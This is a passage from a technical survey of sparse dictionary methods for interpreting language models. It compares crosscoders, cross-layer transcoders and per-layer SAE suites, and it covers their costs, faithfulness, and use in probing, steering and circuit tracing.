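Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs when the total number of latents was the same, but its loss was higher when the training compute was the same. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

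The two results differ because every crosscoder latent has weights for all 18 layers. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents therefore takes about as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, which have 180,000 latents in total.

They also compared the error with the number of latents active across the whole model, and the crosscoder did far better on this comparison. A crosscoder latent counts once, however many layers it writes to, while a feature with copies in separate SAEs counts once per layer. Merging those copies into one latent therefore lowers the count by design. This measure is useful to a researcher who wants a short description of the whole model.

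When each latent was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no width stood out as a good compromise.

### What a wide spread of decoder lengths means

In a random sample of 50 crosscoder latents, most had decoder vectors that were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many latents had long decoder vectors at most or all layers. The decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably, even where the vectors remained long. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream doesn't pass these features along unchanged.

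These results are preliminary and don't establish cross-layer superposition. The crosscoder was trained on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature written once at layer 3 would still be there at layer 10. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual build-up could also come from one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues tested in *fmxcoders* whether latents that write to many layers also depend on many layers. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers of four models. For each latent, they set one layer's input to zero at a time and recorded the relative change in activity, $S_l$. The latent's *functional coherence* is

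$$c = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}$$

Functional coherence is 1 for a latent that depends on one layer and 8 for a latent that depends equally on all eight. It averaged only about 2 on Pythia-410M, while the same formula applied to decoder lengths gave an average above 7.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of standard crosscoders. But if a feature stays in the residual stream for eight layers, an encoder may need only one or two of them to detect it. Their attempts to improve the crosscoder also suggest that depending on more layers isn't what makes latents useful. They first linked the layers' weights through a shared low-rank factorisation, then also hid random layers from the encoder during training. These are the results on Pythia-410M, with the average F1 score on six classification tasks:

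| Design | Functional coherence | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | not applicable | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | about 2 | 47.4 |
| Linked weights | about 2 | 74.3 |
| Linked weights and hidden layers | about 4 | 68.1 |

Linking the weights raised the F1 score without raising coherence, while hiding layers doubled coherence and lowered the F1 score. The last two designs ranked in the same order in all four models, though each result comes from a single training run.

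The sparsity rule can also affect how widely latents appear to spread. The *fmxcoders* experiments limit the number of active latents but do not penalize decoder length, so an active latent can write to all eight layers with no added penalty.

Work on crosscoders that cover two models instead of several layers has found a bias in the other direction. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that summing the decoder lengths encourages latents that belong to only one model, while using a joint length does not. In 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traced some apparently model-specific latents to the training loss. A similar bias could make features look more confined to one layer than they are.

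### Cross-layer transcoders

The basic crosscoder is awkward for tracing how a model reaches its output, because a latent's activity can depend on layers that come after the ones it writes to. Causal versions read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. The best known is the *cross-layer transcoder*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used it in *Circuit Tracing* to replace all of a model's MLPs.

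As in a single-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer, but it helps to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later one. With $r_l$ for the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer $l$, and $m_l$ for that MLP's output:

$$f_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{l}\,r_l), \qquad \hat{m}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{k \to l}\,f_k$$

A single latent at layer 3 could therefore supply the contributions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training these transcoders, says they are motivated by features that persist across layers while changing.

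Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest predictions.

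To trace a particular prompt, researchers add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention weights fixed. These changes guarantee that the outputs match the original model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder uses the same steps as the model.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder is shorter traces. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. One path in the single-layer trace ran through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents at layer 1. A shorter trace is also less likely to break at a dictionary that lacks the relevant latent.

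Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders were better than single-layer ones on some measures and comparable on others. This advantage may not extend to every kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in an image classifier.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

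The Copenhagen example also shows a risk. In the single-layer trace, latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer trace showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works as the single-layer trace suggests, the shorter cross-layer trace gives the wrong mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, tests this objection on a model with known steps. A longer post of the same title gives the details. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes

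$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Single-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table, including one for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer from there.

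One reader objected that a single layer can compute this function, and another asked whether the shortcut would fail on inputs other than true and false. The post doesn't report that test. A lookup table is also much easier to learn here, with only 16 possible inputs, than in a language model.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The researchers had predicted this pattern from their account of skipping. But a transcoder that correctly represented each feature that persists across layers only once, at the layer where it first appears, would also have more active latents in early layers.

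They found a similar contrast in Gemma 2 2B, where almost all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1. They compared existing transcoders from two sources, so skipping may not explain all of the difference.

Their most informative case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the single-layer trace, latents for words about selling combine with latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, and its trace made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

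The steering results are good evidence that the verb latents correspond to something the model uses. They don't show that the cross-layer design caused the omission, since any dictionary can miss a feature. Single-layer transcoders also aren't a reliable standard for judging cross-layer ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of Gemma 3, single-layer transcoders matched the MLPs' response to small input changes less closely than the model's own neurons did.

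### How to test for a skipped step

Ameisen and colleagues tested their cross-layer transcoders by changing latents and comparing the effects in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in later layers. Single-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosine similarities, so this test doesn't show that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful.

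However, it could easily miss a skipped step. Suppose that in the original model A activates B and B activates C, while in the transcoder A activates both B and C directly. Suppressing A lowers C in both, so a researcher has to suppress B without changing A to tell them apart. C should then fall in the original model but not in the transcoder.

Removing latents one at a time can also miss what they contribute, because other latents may supply the same information. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer transcoder latents had no effect when removed alone, probably for this reason. On average, only about 185 latents had an effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

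A similar intervention could test for cross-layer superposition. In the legal-language example, the test would remove layer 3's contribution only from the inputs to the MLPs at layers 4 and 5. If those MLPs still wrote 0.4 and 0.3 on legal text, the layers would be working in parallel. If their contributions disappeared, they must have been responding to layer 3. The toy-model paper recommends this kind of test but doesn't report running it on a language model.

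### Would a different penalty help?

The researchers blame skipping partly on the penalty, which for latent $i$ in Ameisen and colleagues' design is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, f_i\big)$$

Here $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the joint length of all the latent's decoder vectors, so writing to another layer is penalized less than activating a new latent there. The researchers propose summing the lengths instead, which they expect to remove this advantage. They haven't tested the change, but Jakob Hansen tried it on Qwen3 and found little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

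The tanh function may be part of the reason, because it levels off as its input grows. These are the penalties when $\lambda$ and $c f_i$ are both 1:

| | Joint length | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One latent writes a vector of length 1 to one layer | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Two latents each write a vector of length 1 to one layer | 1.52 | 1.52 |

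Even with the sum, one latent that writes to both layers incurs a much smaller penalty than two separate latents. If the penalty were proportional to the summed lengths, as in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, it would be 2 in both cases.

Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, such as five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a latent could still skip steps within those layers.

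## What is gained and lost by covering one layer instead of every layer?

The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents times the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a team can train one very wide dictionary at a single layer or narrower dictionaries at every layer. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI chose a single layer for their commercial models, while Gemma Scope and Llama Scope covered every layer of open models.

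### One layer, many latents

Anthropic's researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they used the residual stream because its vectors are shorter than the MLP's hidden activation vectors, so training takes less compute, and because this choice in theory reduces the problem of cross-layer superposition. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features.

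Training compute is a reason to choose the residual stream over hidden neurons, but not over MLP outputs. MLP outputs have the same length as the stream's vectors, so a dictionary for them would take about as much compute to train as one for the stream.

OpenAI trained its largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* explains only the choice of depth, which was meant to capture many features while avoiding layers specialised in next-token prediction. In early tests on GPT-2 small, dictionaries for the last layer were qualitatively worse than those for layer 8, three-quarters of the way through.

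Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but about 65% of them were dead, which left roughly 12 million live. OpenAI's researchers set each latent's initial encoder row equal to its decoder direction and added the AuxK loss, and only 7% of their latents died. Their dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's but had more live latents, about 15 million.

### Every layer, fewer latents each

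For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also trained wider dictionaries at all of these sites, with about 65,000 latents for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger. They trained dictionaries with up to a million latents only on the residual stream, at a few layers.

Gemma Scope contains 431 dictionaries with 33.9 million latents in total, counting one dictionary for each combination of model, site, layer and width. Anthropic's largest single dictionary has almost exactly as many latents. The Gemma Scope count leaves out the additional dictionaries trained at different sparsity levels for each combination.

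Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of disk space for activations. Eight billion activation vectors from one site in the 9-billion-parameter model take up about 0.1 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Storing them also let the team retrain dictionaries with different settings.

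Training also took a long time. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips take 45 milliseconds to train a dictionary with 131,000 latents on one batch of 4,096 vectors, so 8 billion vectors take about a day. Training one such dictionary at each of the larger model's 126 sites, one after another, would take the same eight chips around four months for a single level of sparsity.

For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, plus a transcoder for each MLP. They trained each in two widths, about 32,000 and 131,000 latents, which makes 256 dictionaries with 21 million latents in total. They argue that tracing circuits often requires dictionaries at several sites, and that publishing a full set spares other researchers from training their own.

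### The same number of latents, used in two ways

Gemma Scope includes both strategies for Gemma 2 2B. The narrowest dictionaries, one at each of the model's 78 sites, have $78 \times 16{,}384 \approx 1.28$ million latents in total. That is close to the 1.05 million in the widest dictionary for layer 12 alone.

| | One wide dictionary at layer 12 | A narrow dictionary at each of 78 sites |
|---|---|---|
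| Total latents | 1.05 million | 1.28 million |
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 4 billion |
| Activation vectors | 16 billion | 312 billion |
| Disk space for the vectors | 0.13 PiB | 2.5 PiB |
| Total latents × training tokens | $16.8 \times 10^{15}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

The wide dictionary takes about 3.3 times as much compute to train, while the narrow ones need about 19 times as much disk space. Collecting the vectors doesn't take more compute for the narrow ones, because one run of the model on a text produces the vectors for all 78 sites. The wide dictionary needs four times as much text, but the model only has to run halfway, through layer 12, to produce its vectors.

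The difference in training compute comes entirely from the number of tokens. With the same L0, a latent in the wide dictionary is active on average one sixty-fourth as often as a latent in a narrow one, so even with four times the tokens, it gets only a sixteenth as many training examples.

Sixteen billion tokens may therefore be too few. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the number of tokens needed before a GPT-4 dictionary stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is its number of latents. A dictionary with 64 times as many latents would then need

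$$64^{0.65} \approx 15$$

times as many tokens. If 4 billion tokens are enough for the narrow dictionaries, the wide one would need about 60 billion, and its training would take 12 times the compute of all 78 narrow ones. This is a rough estimate, since it applies a trend from GPT-4 to a different model and a different sparsity rule.

OpenAI stopped training its largest dictionary before that point for lack of compute. The researchers also tested whether any single latent could classify text by a known property, such as its language. In that dictionary, latents useful for this started to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, more than Gemma Scope used for any dictionary except those with a million latents.

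### What the narrow dictionaries miss

OpenAI's researchers also fitted a formula that predicts a GPT-4 dictionary's error from its number of latents and its L0. With 32 active latents, it reduces to approximately

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}$$

This gives an FVU of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.36 for a million. So 64 times as many latents would reduce the unexplained variance by about 30%. Adding more latents without raising L0 would never bring the FVU below 0.20.

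Extra latents not only lower the error but can also represent rarer concepts. Suppose two features have a length of 4, but one is active on one token in a thousand and the other on one in ten million. A latent for the common feature lowers the average squared error by up to 0.016, and a latent for the rare one by up to 0.0000016, so when latents are scarce, training will nearly always use one for the common feature instead of the rare one.

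*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. The dictionary with 1 million latents has one for popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary with 34 million has one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, though it also activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. The examples fit the pattern, but they don't prove that the smaller dictionary has no latent for the bridge.

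Even a very wide dictionary leaves out a lot of the information in the layer it covers. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, the model's loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also found that many randomly sampled activations of the latents did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

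### What a single layer misses

A dictionary at one layer can't show where the model computed a feature. In the earlier example, a residual-stream dictionary at layer 12 could have latents for both legal language and "a legal word comes next", but it would not show that layers 5 and 9 computed these features, or that one led to the other. A dictionary at layer 3 would miss both features because the model computes them in later layers.

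Any single layer will also suit some purposes better than others. OpenAI's researchers trained dictionaries of equal width and sparsity throughout GPT-2 small. Latents in earlier layers were easier to explain as simple patterns of tokens. Those in later layers were better classifiers for known properties, and each affected the scores of fewer tokens.

The latents of a full suite overlap, however, so 1.28 million latents don't represent 1.28 million different features. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that many of theirs probably overlap. McDougall and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to build crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma Scope 2 by joining latents from single-layer dictionaries. Many of the latents they picked from different layers represented roughly the same concept, so they had to change the method to exclude latents similar to ones already chosen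 at earlier layers.

This overlap could make many latents redundant. Gemma Scope's narrow dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have about 426,000 latents over 26 layers. If every feature had a copy at five of those layers, the latents would represent only about 85,000 different features. However, the copies show how many layers each feature persists through, and a dictionary shared by several similar layers would need fewer copies.

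Covering every layer also requires training settings that work at every layer. In GPT-2 small, the best learning rate varied by up to a factor of two between sites and layers, and dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens before they stopped improving. Gemma Scope used one learning rate throughout and the same number of tokens for all dictionaries of a given width. If the same pattern holds in Gemma 2, its early-layer dictionaries may be further from their best possible performance than the later ones.

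### What recent suites cover

Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released in December 2025, again combines the two strategies, with dictionaries of moderate width at every site and wider ones at four depths. Like *Qwen-Scope*, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* (2026) covers every layer but only one site in each. It uses a small version of Google's newer Gemma 4 and adjusts the sparsity penalty automatically to avoid tuning each layer by hand.

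| Suite | Models | Sites | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, joined head outputs | Every layer | 16,000 and 262,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues, wider set | The same | The same | Four, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth | 16,000 to 262,000, and 1 million for the residual stream only |
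| *Qwen-Scope* | Five Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 27B | Residual stream | Every layer | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Two mixture-of-experts models, 30B and 35B | Residual stream | Every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* | Gemma-4-E2B | Residual stream | Every layer, published as each one is finished | 49,152 |

With residual-stream dictionaries at every layer, a researcher can find the layer where a latent for legal language first appears, but not whether attention or the MLP added the feature there. However, leaving out the attention and MLP outputs cuts the number of latents to train by two thirds. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, dictionaries of 80,000 latents each would total about 5 million latents instead of 15 million.

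To find more fine-grained features, the Qwen team trained wider dictionaries for its two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. But these dictionaries also have 100 active latents per token instead of 50, so comparing them with the narrower ones wouldn't isolate the effect of width.

Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A 26-layer model needs 351 decoders, compared with 26 for single-layer transcoders.

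Some projects still cover very few layers, especially in very large models. The interpretability company Goodfire released only two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). For Llama 3, a much smaller model, it covered only the residual stream at layer 19 (*Understanding and Steering Llama 3*).

Interpreting the latents also takes more work as their total number grows, regardless of which layers they come from. *60 Layers of Interpretability* (Kruger) describes dictionaries for all 60 layers of Gemma-4-31B, with 43,008 latents each, or about 2.6 million in total. The release includes explanations for 50 latents per layer, roughly 0.1% of them.

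## Which site suits which task?

People train dictionaries for tasks such as detecting a concept in a text, changing what the model writes, or tracing how it reached an answer. The best place to train may differ by task. Most of the evidence comes from comparing layers of the residual stream, and very little comes from comparing sites.

### Detecting a concept

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses *sparse probing* to test whether a few latents can identify a known property, such as a text being written in French. It averages each latent's activity over each text, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The benchmark has 35 such yes-or-no tasks, with $k$ set to 1, 2 or 5.

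They trained their own dictionaries on one middle layer per model, but they also tested Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Probing scores rose with depth in both models. OpenAI's researchers had similarly found that latents in later layers of GPT-2 small were better classifiers.

The scores fall within a narrow range, though, and the tasks may be too easy to reveal much difference between layers. In a separate check on Pythia-1B, probing the residual stream directly gave 94% accuracy, and probing a copy of the model with random weights still gave 84%. The random copy has learned nothing about French or nursing, so much of the probe's accuracy must come from which words a text contains.

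Noise in the scores is a smaller problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated the SAEBench tests with new random seeds on a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12. The averages were within 0.012 of the published scores on every measure except a test of removing misleading correlations. That average differed by 0.042, which was within the test's variation between seeds.

A rising score doesn't show that the dictionary helps, because the activations themselves may become easier to classify. In SAEBench, every dictionary beat a probe on the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This baseline is weak because single coordinates of the stream mean little. Sparse probing began on MLP neurons for that reason. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) chose them over the residual stream because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on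 each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons.

A fairer comparison is with an ordinary probe, a classifier that can use the whole activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Ordinary probes did best at layer 20, so the researchers tested dictionary probes there too. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. When they added dictionary probes to the available methods, one was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

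They also made training harder, with very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and the dictionary probes still gave no overall advantage. These are the shares of datasets on which the dictionary probe won:

| Dictionary probe | Ordinary probe it had to beat | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|
| Latents at the last token | Activations at the last token | 2.2% |
| Each latent's highest activity in the text | Activations at the last token | 19.6% |
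| Better of the two above, chosen on validation data | Better of last-token and attention-weighted activations | 8.7% |

Dictionaries had modest success in the middle row partly because only their probe could use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probe a way to use it too, more than half of the dictionaries' wins disappeared.

Training in a middle layer doesn't guarantee latents that are independent of the wording. One latent at layer 20, near the middle of the model, could pick out texts containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. On French translations of the same texts, its AUC fell to 0.64.

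The two studies' results seem to conflict on depth, since sparse probes on Gemma 2 9B scored higher at layer 31 than at layer 20, while ordinary probes peaked at layer 20. The studies used different datasets, and SAEBench averages over the text instead of using the last token. But both results could hold, because late layers might concentrate a property in a few latents even if the full vector is most informative near the middle. Running both kinds of probe on the same texts at every layer would test this.

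Newer dictionaries haven't clearly improved probing results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its design beats the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks at layers 12 and 20, but is only marginally better than other dictionaries on the 113 datasets.

None of these studies compares probing on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* comes closest with its test on ambiguous words, but the test covers one layer of GPT-2 small and uses only the most active latent. The choice of component may matter a great deal for some concepts. Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction latents from MLP dictionaries and suggested that only attention layers produce them. If so, an MLP-output dictionary would be useless for detecting induction, although a residual-stream dictionary could still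 detect it.

### Changing what the model writes

To steer a model, a researcher usually adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, or removes the latent's contribution, while the model generates text. If the change is made early, many later layers can act on it, but they can also distort or counteract it. A late change reaches the output almost intact, but the model may have already done the computation that the researcher wanted to influence.

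The *unlearning* test in SAEBench, which measures the removal of hazardous biological knowledge, gives an example of a change that comes too late. Karvonen and colleagues find latents that are often active in biology texts but rarely in Wikipedia articles, then set them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

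The dictionaries removed concepts best at the earlier layers. At the last layer tested (19 in the smaller Gemma model and 31 in the larger), they scored near zero at every width, even though the same suite's best latents for detecting a concept were at that layer.

A likely reason is that attention has already copied the information elsewhere. When Karvonen and colleagues adapted a test based on the first letters of words, they avoided measuring the effect of removing latents because it always vanishes in later layers, once the information has moved to the final token. The same may happen to biological knowledge, but Karvonen and colleagues used only one set of questions because Gemma 2 2B knew too little to be tested on the others. Dictionaries may also be the wrong tool for removing knowledge, whatever the layer. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Farrell and colleagues in which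 simpler methods removed knowledge of bioweapons more effectively.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* has the most detailed comparison of layers for steering towards or away from a theme. Laptev and colleagues first tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They began with ten latents, one at layer 3 and the rest between layers 18 and 24, and used their matching method to find related latents at other layers. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for theme and coherence.

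Stronger rescaling gave better results but moved the best single layer for intervening towards the start of the model. Intervening at every layer up to a chosen one worked better than intervening at that layer alone, possibly because many small changes disturb the model less than one large one. Both methods beat rescaling only the ten original latents.

They then tried to make the model write about research methods, starting from ten latents at layers 12 to 25. Steering at layer 5 worked best, although none of the original latents were there. That would be a striking result, but Laptev and colleagues say that they didn't tune the settings properly, and their formula for the steering strength favours early layers. With the values they give, the strength at layer $l$ is

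$$s_l = 8\,e^{-0.05\,l}$$

which is 6.2 at layer 5 but only 2.4 at layer 24. The number of latents steered also varied between layers. Folding the thresholds into the weights may offset some of the difference. A fair test would adjust the strength separately at each layer and compare the best results.

Steering several layers to add a theme usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. For the four themes whose starting latent was at layer 12, steering at another layer occasionally worked better.

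All of these comparisons are between sets of latents, so they don't show whether a dictionary is worth using. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests steering at two depths, concludes that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, with experiments that include two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The question is still open, and a failure at one layer could come from a bad choice of either the latent or the layer.

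The choice of latent probably matters a lot for steering. Liu and Deng found that in Llama 3.1 8B, latents that promote particular tokens become common only in later layers. Someone who picks latents by reading the texts that activate them may therefore do badly in early layers, even if other latents there would steer well. A fair comparison of layers would require choosing the latents at each layer by their effect on the output.

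### Tracing a computation

The choice of site makes the most obvious difference for tracing. A trace, or *circuit*, is a graph whose nodes are active latents and whose edges show how strongly one latent affects another.

Suppose the graph uses only residual-stream dictionaries. An edge then connects latent $i$ before a layer to latent $j$ after it. For a small change, with $J_a$ and $J_m$ for the linear effects of the attention layer and the MLP on their inputs, the layer passes the change on as

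$$(I + J_m)(I + J_a) = I + J_a + J_m + J_m J_a$$

The edge is the sum of four terms: the copy that the residual stream carries forward, the effect through attention, the effect through the MLP, and the effect through attention and then the MLP. If the copy contributes 0.6, attention 0.5, the MLP −0.5 and the last term 0, the edge is 0.6, the same as if the layer had done nothing.

An edge between two different tokens is more informative because it must involve attention. But the graph still can't show which head moved the information, or whether the MLP then changed the result.

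Dictionaries on component outputs separate these routes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer, and treat each dictionary's reconstruction error as a separate node. To estimate how much a node matters, they multiply the change in its activity by the gradient of the output, which assumes the model responds linearly to the change. They used the results to correct a biased classifier. If a classifier guesses a person's profession partly from gender, a researcher can inspect the latents it depends on and remove the ones about gender.

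Ge and colleagues avoid the linear approximation in their own graphs by using transcoders for the MLPs and holding the attention weights fixed. For GPT-2 small, they trained 12 dictionaries on the attention outputs, 12 transcoders for the MLPs, and 24 residual-stream dictionaries, one before each attention layer and one before each MLP. Each of these 48 has 24,576 latents and was trained on a billion tokens. Training each one took 20 hours on one GPU, for a total of 960 GPU-hours on a model with only 12 layers. Training one residual-stream dictionary per layer would take 240 GPU-hours.

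A full graph has far too many nodes to read, so *hierarchical attribution* prunes it backwards from the output. A node's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The method removes a low-scoring node as soon as the calculation reaches it, so that paths through that node don't count towards the scores of earlier nodes.

For example, say the threshold is 0.2 and a latent contributes 1.0 to the output through node $u$ and 0.8 through node $w$. Another latent contributes −0.7 through $w$, which leaves $w$ with a score of 0.1. Ordinary attribution would remove $w$ but still count the 0.8 that passes through it, giving the first latent a score of 1.8. Hierarchical attribution gives it 1.0, its contribution in the remaining graph. On 20 indirect object prompts, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the model's output than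 ordinary attribution for graphs of the same size.

The resulting graphs show which components are involved. For example, one attention latent in layer 1 is active inside square brackets. In a string with nested brackets, Ge and colleagues traced its activity to an opening-bracket latent in the output of layer 0's MLP. That latent supplied 104% of the activity inside the outer brackets, 103% inside the inner ones, and 314% after the inner ones had closed. A share above 100% means that other contributions were negative, and at the last position these included one from a closing-bracket latent. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution went through a single head. A residual-only graph could show the link between the bracket and the later tokens, but not that one head and one MLP were responsible.

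In the sentence about WebM video, the latent that predicts "M" after the second "Web" gets 35% of its activity from an "M" latent written by layer 0's MLP. Another 33% comes from seven latents written by layer 0's attention and the MLPs of layers 1 and 3. A residual-stream dictionary just before the induction head might represent all of this as one "M" latent. The graph would be simpler, and possibly better for someone who only wants to know what information the head used, but it wouldn't show that four components supplied that information.

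The graph can also partly explain why the head attended to "M". Ge and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of latents and found that a "Web" latent at the current token matched a latent at "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". A head in layer 2 had written most of the latent at "M". In the indirect object task, the same approach showed that the same heads involved different latents, which a graph of heads alone would not have shown.

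Nobody seems to have tested whether graphs with component dictionaries predict the effects of interventions better than residual-only graphs that are the same size or take the same compute. The case for using component dictionaries is based on what each kind of graph can represent, and on examples like these.

### Replacing many sites at once

A trace that covers every layer also collects every dictionary's error. Ge and colleagues report how well each dictionary does when it alone replaces the original:

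| Replaced in GPT-2 small | Variance explained | L0 | Loss recovered | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention output | 69–92% | 23–127 | 85–99% | 3.214–3.242 |
| One MLP, by a transcoder | 73–94% | 20–95 | 77–99.7% | 3.182–3.217 |
| Residual stream at one point | 85–99% | 7–126 | 98–99.9% | 3.191–3.391 |

As in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has the best scores for variance explained and loss recovered, but also the highest loss.

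The losses in the first two rows shouldn't be compared directly, because the attention dictionaries were probably evaluated on slightly harder text. If both rows used the same text, the intact model's loss would be at most about 3.182. The attention dictionary for layer 5 gives a loss of 3.2145 and recovers 97.8%, so zeroing that one attention output would have to raise the loss by at least 1.5, which is implausible for a single middle layer.

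These figures don't show what happens when all the components are replaced together. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't necessarily rise when the errors are added up. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP outputs. If each has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.2, and neither the outputs nor the errors are correlated, the total error has a variance of $24 \times 0.2 = 4.8$ in a stream with a variance of 24, so the FVU is still 0.2.

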